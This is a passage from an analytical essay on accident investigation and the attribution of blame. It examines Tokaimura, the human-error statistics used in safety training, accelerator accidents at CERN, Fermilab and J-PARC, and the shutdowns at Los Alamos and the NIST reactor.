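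Leveson's questions are more useful for analyzing the regulator's role. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that the official safety review had ruled out a criticality accident at the plant under any circumstances. That conclusion relied heavily on people following the rules. At the time of the accident, the regulator had not inspected the operation since 1992, so it had no way of learning that people weren't following them. The belief that a criticality accident was impossible also delayed the response. The plant had no criticality alarm, and nobody told workers at a nearby lumber yard to leave until about 3 p.m.

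### Whom to blame for Tokaimura

The first official statements suggested that the crew was at fault. Nuclear Engineering International's *Taking toll at Tokai Mura* quoted an industry body as citing a "high likelihood of human error by a worker", and noted in the next sentence that the workers had received almost no training.

An investigator using Reason's tree would probably excuse Ouchi and Shinohara and trace the accident to the system, whether or not they knew they were breaking a rule. They meant to pour the solution but not to cause harm, and no account suggests drink or drugs. Whether they knowingly broke a safe procedure is less clear, and the NRC could not say whether they were unaware of the limit or ignored it. If they were unaware, they would probably pass the substitution test, because other workers with equally little training would probably have used the tank too. If they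 knew they were breaking a rule, the next question is whether the rule was workable and intelligible. The company had already replaced the approved procedure with its own, the approved columns were awkward to empty, and nobody had explained why the shape of a vessel mattered.

The managers are harder to excuse. Those who kept the 1996 manual from the regulator because they expected a refusal knowingly broke a rule they could have followed, which looks like a reckless violation. But the manual authorised the harmless buckets and not the tank, so their clearest offence contributed little directly to the deaths, although workers may have learned from it that the licence was negotiable. The managers' failure to train the crew mattered more, but the evidence that it was reckless is weaker, because several defendants claimed that nobody at the plant understood criticality. That ignorance is itself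 a serious failing in a company licensed to handle enriched uranium.

On 3 March 2003 the Mito District Court convicted six JCO employees of professional negligence. The Japan Times' *Six JCO employees sentenced over fatal '99 nuclear accident* (2003) reports that the head of the plant, Kenzo Koshijima, received three years in prison, suspended for five, and the others between two and three years, also suspended. The court fined the company one million yen. The judges held that the defendants had failed to ensure proper safety training, which is close to the result the tree would give for the managers. But the six also included the crew's surviving supervisor, Yutaka Yokokawa. His training was hardly better than that of the men he supervised, so his conviction is harder to defend, unless he knew something they did not.

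The defence argued that poor inspections made the government partly responsible. The presiding judge called this "just a shift of blame", but he was lenient because other past and present executives were equally responsible. The government's own investigation committee had already listed the licence review and the lack of inspections among seven root causes. The two findings are compatible, since a regulator can contribute to an accident without reducing a manager's duty to his workers. But the court assigned responsibility only within the company. The government "was not a defendant", as the chief cabinet secretary put it after the verdict, and the officials who had approved the plant did not have to explain their decisions. According to Nuke Info Tokyo, the official who conducted the safety review had come to the regulator from the state corporation that was buying the solution. Dekker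 asks who draws the line, and in this case it was fairly clearly the state, which brought the prosecution.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed that poor oversight was a root cause of the Tokaimura accident. It then reviewed all seven causes and decided that none required changes to its own programme. It gave specific reasons, including routine inspections and compulsory alarms, but it too had an interest in the outcome because it was assessing its own work.

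### Eighty per cent human error

Safety training often includes the claim that people cause most accidents. The U.S. Department of Energy's handbook attributes about 80% of accidents to people and the rest to equipment failures. It attributes 30% of the human share to mistakes by individual workers and 70% to weaknesses in the organisation. If these are shares of events, individual workers account for 24% of accidents (0.8 × 0.3) and organisations for 56%. The handbook uses the figures to argue against blaming workers, but people tend to remember the 80% figure.

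The evidence in the handbook is of mixed quality. One study of the American nuclear industry attributed three-quarters of significant events between 1995 and 1999 to human error. Another found that human error was a common factor in 21 of 26 cases of damaged fuel, but this is a small sample, and calling something a common factor is a much weaker claim than calling it a cause.

A third study, by the Idaho laboratory for the NRC, found human error in 79% of events, with four latent failures for every active one in those events. It also found problems with design or design changes in 81% of the events that involved human error, so 64% of all events involved both. An analyst who recorded the design problem first could therefore have reported, from the same data, that at least 64% of events stemmed from design. The percentages for human error and design add up to more than 100 because most events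 involved both.

The same effect is visible in four of the accidents above, depending on where the investigator stops.

| Accident | Last human act | Equipment or design | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, 1970 | An ordinary transfer | Bend in the pipe held the solvent | Belief that controls were very effective |
| Idaho, 1978 | Operator lowered the pressure | Leaking valve, alarm out of order | Outdated procedure, loss of experienced staff |
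| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Operators throttled the pumps | Stuck valve, misleading light | Lesson of Davis-Besse not passed on |
| Tokaimura, 1999 | Crew poured the seventh batch | Wide tank, low drain cock | No training, unreviewed manual |

If an investigator stops at the last human act, two or three of the four accidents count as human error, depending on how one judges the Idaho operator. If the investigator stops at the equipment, all four count as design or equipment problems. An investigator who goes on to the organisation can find a problem there in all four, although the evidence for Windscale is thin. Someone also designed, installed or maintained every piece of equipment that failed, so a determined analyst could attribute all four accidents to human error. Four hand-picked accidents cannot establish the true rate of human error, but they show how much the stop rule can change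 the measured rate.

How causes are labelled matters as much as where the analysis stops. GNEII's *Human Performance Improvement (HPI) Overview* (2016), a set of training slides, repeats the 80% figure but counts "equipment flaws" as organisational weaknesses, which are part of that 80%. By this classification, a badly designed valve would count as human error, while a well-designed valve that broke would count as equipment failure.

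Even a consistent count would not show what to fix. The handbook concludes from its 80% figure that reducing human error will reduce events. That is true, but it leaves open whether training or a narrower tank would do so for less money. The figure also leaves out the occasions when an operator noticed a fault and prevented an accident, because those seldom become events. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Energy replaced many of the codes that its sites use to classify human error. A site that compares its totals from before and after the change could easily mistake the effect of the new codes for a change in how often its workers make errors.

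## Particle accelerator accidents, 1978–2013

A particle accelerator uses electric fields to speed up a beam of particles, such as protons, and magnets to steer it. Because the beam is dangerous, people normally stay out of the tunnel while it is on and run the machine from a control room, much as Los Alamos ran its critical assemblies remotely after Slotin's death. An operator therefore has few chances to cause an accident with a slip of the hand. Engineers make many of the important safety decisions years earlier, when they choose how strong a support has to be or which faults should stop the beam.

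### Bugorski at Protvino

Anatoli Bugorski's accident is the best-known exception. In the summer of 1978, at the Institute for High Energy Physics in Protvino, he was checking faulty equipment at the U-70 synchrotron, the largest accelerator in the Soviet Union. He leaned over the equipment while the beam was on, and the protons passed through his head, but he survived.

The usual account is that the safety mechanisms failed, but it does not specify which ones or why. The institute does not seem to have published an investigation, and most of the story comes from magazine articles published years later. If a lock was supposed to keep people out while the beam was on and it failed, the main problem was design or maintenance. If Bugorski walked past a working warning light, he was at least partly at fault. If the control room staff knew he was coming and had promised to stop the beam, one of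 them made the active error. The public record does not have enough detail to show which of these happened.

### The failed joint at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a 27 km ring of superconducting magnets. Their cables carry current without electrical resistance as long as liquid helium keeps them extremely cold. In each of the ring's eight sectors, one current flows through all the main bending magnets in turn, and through the soldered joints between them.

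Protons first went round the Large Hadron Collider on 10 September 2008. Nine days later, with no beam in the machine, engineers were raising the current in sector 3-4, the last sector they had to prepare for high current. A joint between two magnets failed at about 8,700 amperes.

A good joint has a resistance of less than a billionth of an ohm. CERN's engineers later estimated that this one had about 220 billionths, based on slight warming that instruments had recorded in a test a few days before the accident. At 8,700 amperes, that resistance produces about 0.002 volts and 17 watts of heat. This is very little heat, but it was concentrated in a short length of cable, and a superconductor that gets too warm stops superconducting. Its resistance then jumps, which produces more heat and warms more of the cable.

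The protection system reacted to a fault in the connections between magnets only when the voltage reached about 1 volt, roughly 500 times what the bad joint had been producing. When the cable stopped superconducting, the voltage passed that level in less than a second, and the system cut the power. But the current in such a large set of magnets takes a minute or more to die away. It kept flowing across the melted joint as an electric arc, which burned through the wall holding the helium.

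The helium escaped into the vacuum space that insulates the magnets, where it warmed and expanded. Relief devices on the outer casing opened and released about six tonnes of it into the tunnel. As CERN explained in *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008), engineers had designed these devices for a slower release. The pressure in the casing rose until it pushed magnets along the tunnel with more force than their supports could bear. The moving magnets caused further damage, but nobody was hurt in the incident.

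Sector 3-4 contains 154 bending magnets and 55 shorter units that mainly hold focusing magnets. Workers had to bring 39 of the bending magnets and 14 of the shorter units to the surface, and by December CERN planned to rebuild 39 of the 53 removed units with new cores. Soot from the arc had got into the beam pipes, and chips of insulation had travelled far beyond the damaged magnets.

The day after the failure, CERN (2008) expected a shutdown of at least two months, because the sector had to be warmed up before repairs could begin. By January the plan was to restart in the summer, according to CERN Courier's *Mobilizing for the LHC* (2009). Protons did not circulate again until November 2009, fourteen months after the accident.

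### Bad soldering and bad design

*What spoiled the CERN party*, an article in the Indian news magazine Frontline, attributed the fault to "nothing more than bad soldering". The soldering probably was bad, but nobody can prove it because the arc destroyed the joint. CERN wrote that the precise origin would "always remain speculative". Its engineers produced similar defects in the laboratory by departing far from the soldering procedure, which suggests that someone at CERN or a contractor soldered the joint badly and that the inspection missed it.

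A bad joint of this kind is hard to find because a magnet can pass a full-current test even when one of its joints has far too much resistance. More sensitive measurements in other sectors later revealed no further bad joints among those that workers had made in the tunnel, but they did reveal two suspicious joints inside magnets built by industrial suppliers. Both magnets had reached full current when CERN tested them individually, and again when it tested complete sectors.

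The LHC has about 10,000 high-current joints between its main magnets. If workers spoil an average of one joint in 10,000, the chance of at least one bad joint is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. More careful soldering and inspection would lower that chance, but designers would still have to plan for a joint that fails.

CERN's designers had left two weaknesses that did not make the joint fail but together turned a local fault into a year's work. No instrument measured the joints sensitively enough to give a warning. With a good detector, CERN would probably have needed to make only one repair. The relief devices were also too small. With larger ones, the arc would still have burned through the helium enclosure, but the pressure would have moved fewer magnets, or none.

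CERN corrected both weaknesses. It planned a new system to detect abnormal resistance throughout the machine, with about 2,000 more electronic crates and 160 km of signal cable. It also planned to increase the total opening for escaping helium 40-fold, starting with changes possible while a sector was still cold. The larger openings were meant to handle twice the flow of September 2008, so the original ones had probably been too small by a factor of ten or more. Because CERN remained cautious about the joints themselves, it ran the LHC at roughly half its design energy until early 2013, then shut it down and reinforced the joints.

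CERN's director general, Robert Aymar, said in a statement released with the interim findings, "This incident was unforeseen." He was probably right, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should have foreseen it. The failure of a joint was fairly easy to imagine in a machine with 10,000 joints. The size of the helium release was harder to predict, and hindsight bias makes it look more obvious now. The original calculation for the relief devices would be the best evidence, because it should show whether the designers considered an arc.

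### The magnet support of 2007

Eighteen months before the joint failed, CERN had an accident caused entirely by faulty design. On 27 March 2007, its engineers were pressure-testing an inner triplet, a row of three magnets that focuses the beam just before the protons collide. Fermilab, a US national laboratory near Chicago, had assembled the triplet. A support inside one of the magnets broke at 20 atmospheres, Scientific American reported in *Particle Collider Magnet Failure Blamed on Faulty Engineering*.

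Gas in a closed vessel pushes equally on both ends if they have the same area, so the forces cancel. In the triplet the load was uneven, which left a force along the length of the magnet that only the supports could resist. IEEE Spectrum's *Big Magnet Glitch at World's Top Particle Accelerator* gives this force as about 15 tons. A pressure of 20 atmospheres produces that much force on a disc only 30 cm across.

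Fermilab (2007) announced within a week that the magnets had an "intrinsic design flaw". The specification required the magnets to withstand 20 atmospheres in use and 25 in the acceptance test. But the engineering design did not account for the lengthwise force, and no one raised this in any of the four design reviews. Fermilab and CERN independently did the calculation on 28 March, the day after the support broke, and both found the supports too weak.

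James Kerby, who managed Fermilab's accelerator work for the LHC, told IEEE Spectrum that the forces were known: "We're aware of them, and we didn't properly account for them." This was an ordinary human error. Somebody preparing the design omitted a step they knew how to do, much as an operator might forget to open a valve. The glass-fibre laminate broke because people had given it a load they had not calculated, though the term "design fault" alone could suggest a weakness in the laminate itself.

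The error was a latent condition for years, since the reviews took place between 1998 and 2002. The four reviews were probably not independent. If they had been, and each had a 50% chance of catching the error, all four would have missed it only one time in 16. Reviewers usually check the calculations in the design documents, so a force missing from those documents could be a common cause of failure in all four reviews. Comparing the reviews with the quick calculation made after the failure is slightly unfair, because by then a broken support showed the engineers where to look.

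There are still good reasons to distinguish a designer's error from an operator's. A designer usually has months and colleagues to check the work, while the person in the control room may have minutes. A designer's error is also repeated in every copy of the product. Fermilab had built nine triplets with the same flaw, one of them a spare, and its *Preparations for Magnet Repairs Proceed* counts 18 sets of supports that needed repair. On the other hand, a designer may make thousands of decisions on one project and not learn which was wrong until something breaks. An investigator can call the supports a design fault to identify what needs fixing, but the label doesn't establish whether anyone was careless, and it shouldn't be used to suggest that nobody made a mistake.

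According to Fermilab's *Inner Triplet Successfully Completes Pressure Test*, engineers repaired the triplet by adding four metal cartridges to the magnet at each end. The cartridges limited how far each magnet could move inside its casing. Each cartridge contained an aluminium alloy tube and a rod of Invar, a steel that hardly changes length with temperature. The reinforced triplet then passed its pressure test.

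### The leak at J-PARC

The Japan Proton Accelerator Research Complex (J-PARC) is in Tokaimura, the site of the 1999 JCO accident. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) and KEK, Japan's main laboratory for accelerator physics, run it jointly. In its hadron hall, protons strike a small block of gold and produce other particles for physics experiments.

The accelerator normally delivered about 3 × 10^13 protons to the gold over two seconds. At 11:55 a.m. on 23 May 2013, it delivered 2 × 10^13 in five milliseconds. The peak rate was about 250 times higher than usual, so the heat could not flow quickly enough into the water-cooled copper under the gold.

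In *Radioactive Material Leak at the Hadron Experimental Facility of J-PARC*, Koseki and Naito (2014) trace the surge to the power supply of a magnet that evens out the flow of protons. The power supply did not respond properly to its control signal for the first 0.3 seconds of the delivery, then recovered and jumped to 159 amperes, which threw the protons out almost all at once. The control voltage on a circuit board had become unstable because the designers had underestimated how much heat a small voltage regulator would give off.

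As with the Fermilab magnets, an earlier miscalculation had been built into the equipment. The power supply needed more than six milliseconds to shut down after detecting a fault, so even an automatic shutdown would have been too slow once the surge began. By then, the mismatch between signal and current had already lasted 0.3 seconds, about 60 times as long as the surge. A system that stopped the beam at the first sign of the mismatch would probably have saved the target, but the existing system only issued a warning.

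Some of the gold melted, and part of it probably boiled. About six months later, inspectors found a hole roughly 1 mm wide in the target and gold splashed on a window behind it (Bessho, 2022, *Recovery from the great earthquake in 2011 and a radioactive material leak*). The vapour carried radioactive material out of the target's container, which was not airtight. The material then passed through gaps in the concrete shielding into the hall, where people were working.

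### What the staff thought was happening

Early press reports were harsh on the people in the control room. The Japan Times' *J-PARC leak signals poor sense of crisis* (2013) described a researcher who decided there was no danger and restarted the equipment 13 minutes after the alarm. Physics Today's *Japanese physics lab ignores radiation leak* (2013), summarising a Japanese newspaper, reported that the scientists ignored alarms and carried on. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's editorial *Explosion at experiment facility “Unforeseen” again?* criticised staff for turning on an exhaust fan "unthinkingly".

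The official timeline describes the events differently. JAEA and KEK's *大強度陽子加速器施設Ｊ-ＰＡＲＣハドロン実験施設における放射性物質の漏えいについて（第二報）* (2013), a report to Japan's nuclear regulator, lists what the staff did and why. The table gives the main steps.

| Time on 23 May | What staff did | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12:06–12:08 | Reset the alarms, fired one test pulse and restarted the beam | Similar alarms were common, and the test pulse looked normal |
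| 12:15–12:30 | Adjusted the beam after the output of particles fell to about 40% | The beam had moved slightly off the target |
| 14:26 | Stopped the beam after radiation in the hall reached ten times the usual level | To see whether the radiation would change |
| 15:15 | Turned on the exhaust fans for about 15 minutes | To find out whether the radiation monitors were working |
| 15:32 | Restarted the beam, until 16:15 | A badly aimed beam seemed to be making the air radioactive |
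| 17:30 | Turned the fans on again and began clearing the hall | To lower the dose to people inside |
| 23:00 | Decided not to notify the authorities | The leak seemed confined to the hall, with low doses |

Many of these reasons come from interviews after the accident, and some may be tidier than what people thought at the time. Still, by these accounts, people investigated the alarms and reached the wrong explanation several times.

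The substitution test counts against blaming the shift crew for the first restart, because another crew with the same habits would probably have restarted too. Two of the alarms appeared fairly often, and a similar fault in another part of the extraction system occurred every few months. The crew followed the normal restart procedure. One signal, a power supply "tracking error", had never appeared before, and the engineer responsible for the power supply could not explain it. But it reset in the usual way, and no rule required him to keep the beam off until he understood it.

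The decisions about the fans are harder to defend. By 15:15 the staff had already considered that radioactive air might be leaking, in which case running the fans to test the monitors could release it outdoors, but they thought the level was too low to matter. When the reading fell, they correctly concluded that the air was radioactive. But they turned the fans on again at 17:30, with the approval of the radiation protection supervisor, who was at KEK's campus in another city. Monitors at the boundary of the controlled area would have shown the release, but nobody checked them that day.

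Information also moved slowly between people who each knew part of what had happened. At about 14:00 a KEK employee noticed the high radiation and advised some of the others to leave, but the general evacuation did not begin until three and a half hours later. A specialist on the beam system suspected during the afternoon that the target was damaged, and told the manager of the hall's equipment at 17:18. The fans started again twelve minutes later. J-PARC reported to the education ministry in *大強度陽子加速器施設Ｊ－ＰＡＲＣにおける放射性物質の漏えい事案等に対する取組について* (2013) that the hall's own control room could not display the radiation readings.

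Of the 102 people who had entered the area, 34 received measurable doses of between 0.1 and 1.7 millisieverts. The highest dose equals 0.17 rem, the unit used for the Los Alamos accidents, and is less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. That night the radiation protection supervisor had estimated internal doses of only a few thousandths of a millisievert, hundreds of times too low for the worst case. Bessho puts the highest total dose at the site boundary at 0.17 microsieverts, about a ten-thousandth of the highest worker's dose.

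J-PARC did not notify the authorities until the evening of 24 May, about 33 hours after the target broke. Several managers had believed that a leak inside a controlled area was reportable only above a certain limit, and nobody at the meeting on the first night objected. They changed their minds after a neighbouring nuclear laboratory asked why its radiation monitors had shown higher readings the previous afternoon, at times that matched the running of the fans. The same day, another institute found contamination on the shoes of one of its researchers, who had left J-PARC before staff began checking people.

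### How the inquiry divided the causes

J-PARC grouped the failures under the leak, the exposure of workers and the late report, and found faults in both the equipment and the management of safety, without ranking them. It traced both to a failure to recognise how much more powerful the new accelerator was than older ones, which left staff unprepared for abnormal events. KEK and JAEA also managed their own facilities on the site separately, with different attitudes to safety, and some of the responsible people were away when the accident happened.

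The claim that nobody had imagined a broken target applies only to the hadron hall. JAEA and KEK describe two other targets at J-PARC whose designers had planned for a break. The mercury target stood inside several containers, with sensors that stopped the beam if mercury leaked, and the neutrino target sat in a sealed iron vessel full of helium. The designers of the hadron hall therefore had examples of better containment on the same site, which makes their omission a good deal less excusable than the faulty regulator. However, the hall's beam was much weaker than the beams at the other two targets and may have seemed less dangerous.

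J-PARC inspected its own safety management and rated 35 of 51 items as good. It found problems with the other 16, including a lack of drills for radioactive leaks and unclear rules for reporting. A panel of outside experts met six times and endorsed the remedies. But KEK and JAEA had appointed the panel, and J-PARC had drafted the main proposals the panel approved, so the endorsement is weaker evidence than a separate investigation would have been.

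### Names in public

Senior staff spoke openly about the accidents in both Japan and the United States. Ikeda (2013), the centre's director, apologised in *The Accident at the J-PARC Hadron Experimental Facility* eight days after the accident. In a news report preserved by the Japan Disasters Digital Archive, Taichi Miura, the head of its safety division, admitted that its thinking about releases had been "too lax". KEK stated that it was primarily responsible for the hall's design, construction and operation. At Fermilab, the director, Pier Oddone, wrote on the laboratory's website that it had taken "a pratfall on the world stage", and Kerby discussed the missing force with a journalist.

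None of these laboratories publicly blamed the people who had made the errors. CERN's follow-up report does not name whoever soldered the joint or sized the relief devices, and Fermilab's announcement did not name the engineer who left out the force. The Japanese timeline identifies staff by job or letter, recording that "KEK employee B" proposed the fans and switched them on. Colleagues could easily have worked out who this was, though strangers could not. In Bugorski's accident, the victim is famous but the people responsible for the safety equipment are unknown.

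This restraint probably made it easier to publish the reasoning behind some 80 decisions, including several embarrassing ones. It may also reflect how little harm the accidents did. Chernobyl and Tokaimura led to deaths and to criminal trials in which the defendants were publicly named. Nobody died in the accidents at CERN or J-PARC, so their anonymous reports do not show how either laboratory would have treated its staff after a fatal one.

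### Restarting J-PARC

Engineers replaced the faulty circuit board at J-PARC and cut the power supply's maximum current from 340 to 120 amperes. The beam now shuts down in less than one millisecond if the power supply's current doesn't match its signal. A new target sits in an airtight chamber, with monitors to detect radioactivity in the gas inside. Workers also sealed the shielding around it, and the plans for the hall included a filtered exhaust, which the hall had lacked.

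The centre appointed a deputy director in charge of safety and required KEK's facility managers to be based on site. It also created an "alert status" between normal running and an emergency. When something unusual happens, such as an exhaust fan stopping, the facility manager now has to gather the people concerned and pool their information before anyone decides what to do. This rule would probably have brought the beam specialist and the radiation staff together hours earlier on 23 May 2013.

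The other experimental facilities resumed work in February and May 2014. The hadron hall restarted on 24 April 2015, almost two years after the leak. Before the hall restarted, experts advising the regional government reviewed the changes (Ibaraki Prefecture, 2015). They also examined a January 2015 fire at the facility with the mercury target, and asked the whole centre to improve how it controlled changes to equipment and purchases.

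## Two laboratory shutdowns: Los Alamos in 2004 and the NIST reactor in 2021

CERN, Fermilab and J-PARC did not publicly name the people whose mistakes had led to their accidents. In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos, Peter Nanos, stopped most of the laboratory's work and openly accused staff of flouting the rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was more restrained in 2021, after a fuel element overheated at its research reactor. It listed faults in training, tools and management, but also concluded that the reactor's operators had a "culture of complacency".

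### Los Alamos stops work

On 7 July 2004 Los Alamos staff reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate student. The laboratory's director, Pete Nanos, suspended operations across the laboratory on 16 July. He wrote to staff that the wilful flouting of rules had to stop, no matter how many people he had to fire.

*Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that managers then sorted the work into 384 activities. They classed 341 as low risk, such as office work, and almost all of these resumed by mid-August. The 18 most hazardous, which included work with nuclear materials, mostly resumed between October and February. Some urgent work continued throughout under special supervision. The shutdown officially ended on 27 May 2005, more than ten months after it began.

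Nobody knows exactly what the 2004 shutdown cost, because Los Alamos did not record how much time people spent on it. The laboratory estimated $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for the laboratory, gave an upper limit of $370 million. The two counted partly resumed work differently. If a unit with labour costs of $10,000 a day had resumed only its low-risk work, which normally took 40% of its time, Los Alamos would count $6,000 a day as the cost of the shutdown, while NNSA would count the full $10,000 until the unit had resumed everything. NNSA also included far more overhead. The laboratory spent about $2 billion a year, so the two figures were roughly 6% and 18% of its annual budget.

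The missing disks had never existed, although somebody had entered inventory numbers for them. According to GAO, the employees responsible later falsified the records to cover up the error. Nanos was therefore right that people had broken the rules and hidden it, though he was mistaken in thinking that secrets had gone missing.

The original error was much less serious than the falsification. Los Alamos had about 35,000 classified disks and drives, so if one record in 10,000 was wrong, the inventory would contain three or four mistakes. During the shutdown the laboratory destroyed about 15,000 of the disks and drives and moved the rest into 20 central vaults run by security specialists. This made a repeat less likely, whatever the staff thought of the rules. Falsifying a record is deliberate, so managers could still punish it under a just culture.

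The published account of the laser accident is much less detailed. The student was not wearing the required eye protection, and laboratory officials said that employees had disregarded procedures and then tried to cover up the accident. An undergraduate normally works under supervision, so to determine who was responsible, an investigator would also need to know what the supervisor had told the student, who had checked whether the laser was off, and whether an interlock could have blocked the beam.

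The effect on staff is also poorly documented. Every employee had to meet a supervisor to confirm their commitment to safety and security. Scientists who could not do their experiments wrote papers or caught up on less hazardous work, and staff who ran weapons simulations worked overtime to recover lost time. The laboratory sent several groups of visiting researchers home. Some employees attacked Nanos on a public blog, and he left in May 2005. We can't tell from the blog how many people were angry, and GAO did not measure morale or resignations.

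Senior managers said they had acted on a worsening trend as well as the two incidents. Los Alamos had recorded 98 safety, security and environmental occurrences in the year to June 2004, compared with 81 in the 2002 fiscal year. This is weak evidence of a worsening trend. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five. The number could also have risen because people had become more willing to report.

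### The latch at the NIST reactor

NIST's reactor in Gaithersburg, Maryland, produces neutrons for experiments. It has 30 fuel elements, and operators refuel it about seven times a year. They work from above with the lid on, using long tools that pass through a slotted guide called the index plate. Each element has a bar at the top, which the operator turns until it locks into the grid that holds the core in place. A spring keeps the bar there. If the bar is not locked, coolant flow can lift the element out of position, leaving it with too little cooling.

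An unlatched element would melt in about a minute at full power, according to *Independent Nuclear Safety Consultant Assessment of the Root Cause Analysis* (Lake, Osborne and colleagues, 2023). NIST commissioned the review under its settlement with the NRC, which regulates the reactor.

On 4 January 2021 a crew rearranged the fuel in the NIST reactor. Physics Today's *Radiation incident at NIST reactor is linked to staff turnover* reports that the shift supervisor was new to the role and had done only four latch checks before. The crew used the tools incorrectly and did not consult the written procedures. A newly licensed operator later said they had not known that a badly latched fuel element could cause a radiation incident.

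Possible staff exposure to COVID-19 then delayed the restart to 3 February. In the meantime, operators started the coolant pumps 44 times to maintain the temperature. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that these starts probably moved the element further out of place. The procedure called for another check after the last pump start, but the training did not mention it, and the crew did not do it. The table shows how the element got past each check.

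| Check | What it should reveal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the tool, with the pumps off | An element sitting too high | The crew blamed an odd reading on the new tools |
| Rotation of the tool against marks on the index plate | A bar that is not fully turned | Nobody repeated it after the last pump start |
| Unsteady power during start-up | Coolant boiling around a displaced element | The swings were smaller than in earlier cases, and the procedure set no limit |

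As the reactor approached full power on 3 February, its power suddenly dropped. Readings rose rapidly on several radiation monitors, including one for fission products and one in the exhaust stack. When the stack monitor reached 50,000 counts a minute, the reactor shut down automatically and the ventilation system sealed the building. Staff declared an alert and ended it later that day. A camera later showed the element tilted and out of its seat. It had exceeded the legal temperature limit of 842°F (450°C) and partly melted. Radiation doses to workers and the public stayed within the legal limits.

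The checks were much less independent than they looked, because the same inexperienced crew latched the fuel and checked it with the same tools. The dimensions of those tools had begun to change in early 2017. According to *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Special Inspection Report No. 05000184/2022201* (2022), operators could no longer verify that an element was latched because of these changes. Another crew with the same training would probably have missed the fault, and a more experienced one might have too.

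Alternatively, the crew may have latched the element correctly and then knocked it loose. NIST's engineers found that the spring could store a twist, so that dropping the tool on top of the element might release the bar. Lake and colleagues objected that NIST had not systematically ruled out other explanations.

The reactor had lost 15 operators since 2015. Phillips (2022), one of four outside experts who reviewed the accident for NIST, pointed out that other federal employers, such as the NRC, could pay reactor operators much more. AIP adds that trainees had taken part in fewer refuellings because of the pandemic.

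Turnover does not explain the reactor's earlier problems. From 1981 to 2006, operators found 18 unlatched elements in 12 of the reactor's roughly 378 refuellings. Lake and colleagues calculated that at this rate, about two more refuellings would leave an element unlatched in the next ten years. Operators had caught 18 of 19 unlatched elements, or about 95%, so the chance of a melted element over those ten years was about 10%. That is roughly 1% a year, or ten times what the reviewers considered typical for minor core damage at research reactors.

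Even this estimate may be too low. Operators had found 14 of the 18 elements in tests with the coolant flowing, and around 2009 the reactor's staff stopped relying mainly on such height checks. They kept a height check with the pumps off, but it had caught only two, and the reviewers doubted that it was precise enough to count as a second safeguard. The rotation check could work if somebody did it properly and at the right time.

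### What NIST and its regulator found

In May 2021, NIST first gave the possible causes as inadequate training and procedures, unenforced rules and poor methods of checking the latch. The working group that investigated for NIST later named five root causes, and a subcommittee of the reactor's safety committee added two more. The final list also included poor management oversight of refuelling staff, weak management of change and a culture of complacency in the operations group.

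The NRC's inspectors considered this analysis incomplete. They found inadequate audits and problems that senior managers had known about but not fixed. They also listed seven apparent violations of the reactor's licence or federal rules. Two concerned the overheated element and its position in the core. Three concerned procedures for handling fuel, starting the reactor and responding to an emergency. The other two were failing to check the latch properly and changing tools without the required licence amendment.

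The regulator also contributed to the oversight problem. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight* found that the regulator's inspectors had not directly watched a latch check at the reactor in the five years before the accident. It found the same inspection practices at two other research reactors where fuel problems had occurred.

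NIST and the NRC settled the case through mediation in May and June 2022, resulting in a confirmatory order, a legally binding change to the reactor's licence, dated 1 August. Nuclear News' *NIST gets confirmatory order 18 months after research reactor fuel failure* (2022) reports that NIST promised improvements in training, staffing, procedures, emergency response and safety culture.

Because the fuel had exceeded its temperature limit, NIST needed the NRC's permission to restart. It applied in October 2021. ANS's *Root causes of NIST reactor alert point to operator training* reports that the request depended on completing 18 corrective actions. The NRC audited the plans, inspected the work and gave permission on 10 March 2023, just over two years after the accident.

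Several of the changes dealt directly with the latch. Operators now had to confirm with a camera that each bar was in place, and a second person had to repeat the rotation check. Lake and colleagues thought the corrective actions would probably prevent another undetected unlatched element. They were less impressed by the response to complacency, which called for developing a plan but included no step for carrying it out. In the tracking table, one corrective action read only "Revamp CAP", meaning the corrective action programme, and another's description was just the letter "t". Lake and colleagues sampled 15 completed actions and found that staff had closed four on the promise of doing something later.

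### Culture as a cause

After Chernobyl, "safety culture" became a common term in accident reports, and both Los Alamos and NIST used the idea. At Los Alamos, officials said employees knew the rules but had long considered the precautions cumbersome and unnecessary. NNSA's local manager said the laboratory was ten years behind other DOE sites in safety practices.

Much of the evidence for this was the opinion of managers, who had reason to blame their employees' attitudes. GAO also cites a 2001 report to the laboratory's management in which staff said that excessive safety and security requirements hindered their research. The staff may have undervalued safety, or some of the requirements may have been badly designed.

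The 11 incidents that Los Alamos listed in support of the shutdown have little in common. They include a fall from a ladder, an acid splash, a plutonium contamination and a crane that hit a power line. A shared attitude could have contributed to all of them, but so could the laboratory's size, since thousands of people did hazardous work there. A claim about culture therefore needs a comparison with similar laboratories. Brad Lee Holian, a Los Alamos physicist, argued in Physics Today in December 2004 that the laboratory's safety record was no worse than theirs.

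The case is stronger at NIST. Mason (2022), another of the outside experts and by then the director of Los Alamos, noted that latching problems had occurred when the staff were more experienced. He took the failure to resolve their causes as a sign of deeper problems with safety culture. The records partly support him. Lake and colleagues found that past investigations had been shallow and that the usual response to a problem was only to return to compliance with the rules. These habits left dated evidence, so an inspector could have noticed them before 2021. They also explain why the same fault kept coming back, which a list of separate faults does not.

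There is a good case against NIST's attribution of complacency to "the reactor operations group". Operators did not set their own pay or control the tool changes and the training programme. The term also describes the newest operator badly, because someone who has never heard that an unlatched element is dangerous cannot be complacent about the danger. It fits managers who knew about the earlier cases much better.

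Safety culture is also difficult to measure. The *Independent Third-Party Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment* (2023), which NIST commissioned under the order, began with a survey that 96% of the reactor's operations and engineering staff completed. The scores were much higher than the assessors had seen at average-performing nuclear power plants. But people were far more critical in interviews, and the assessors gave the interviews more weight and rated the culture "Marginally Effective".

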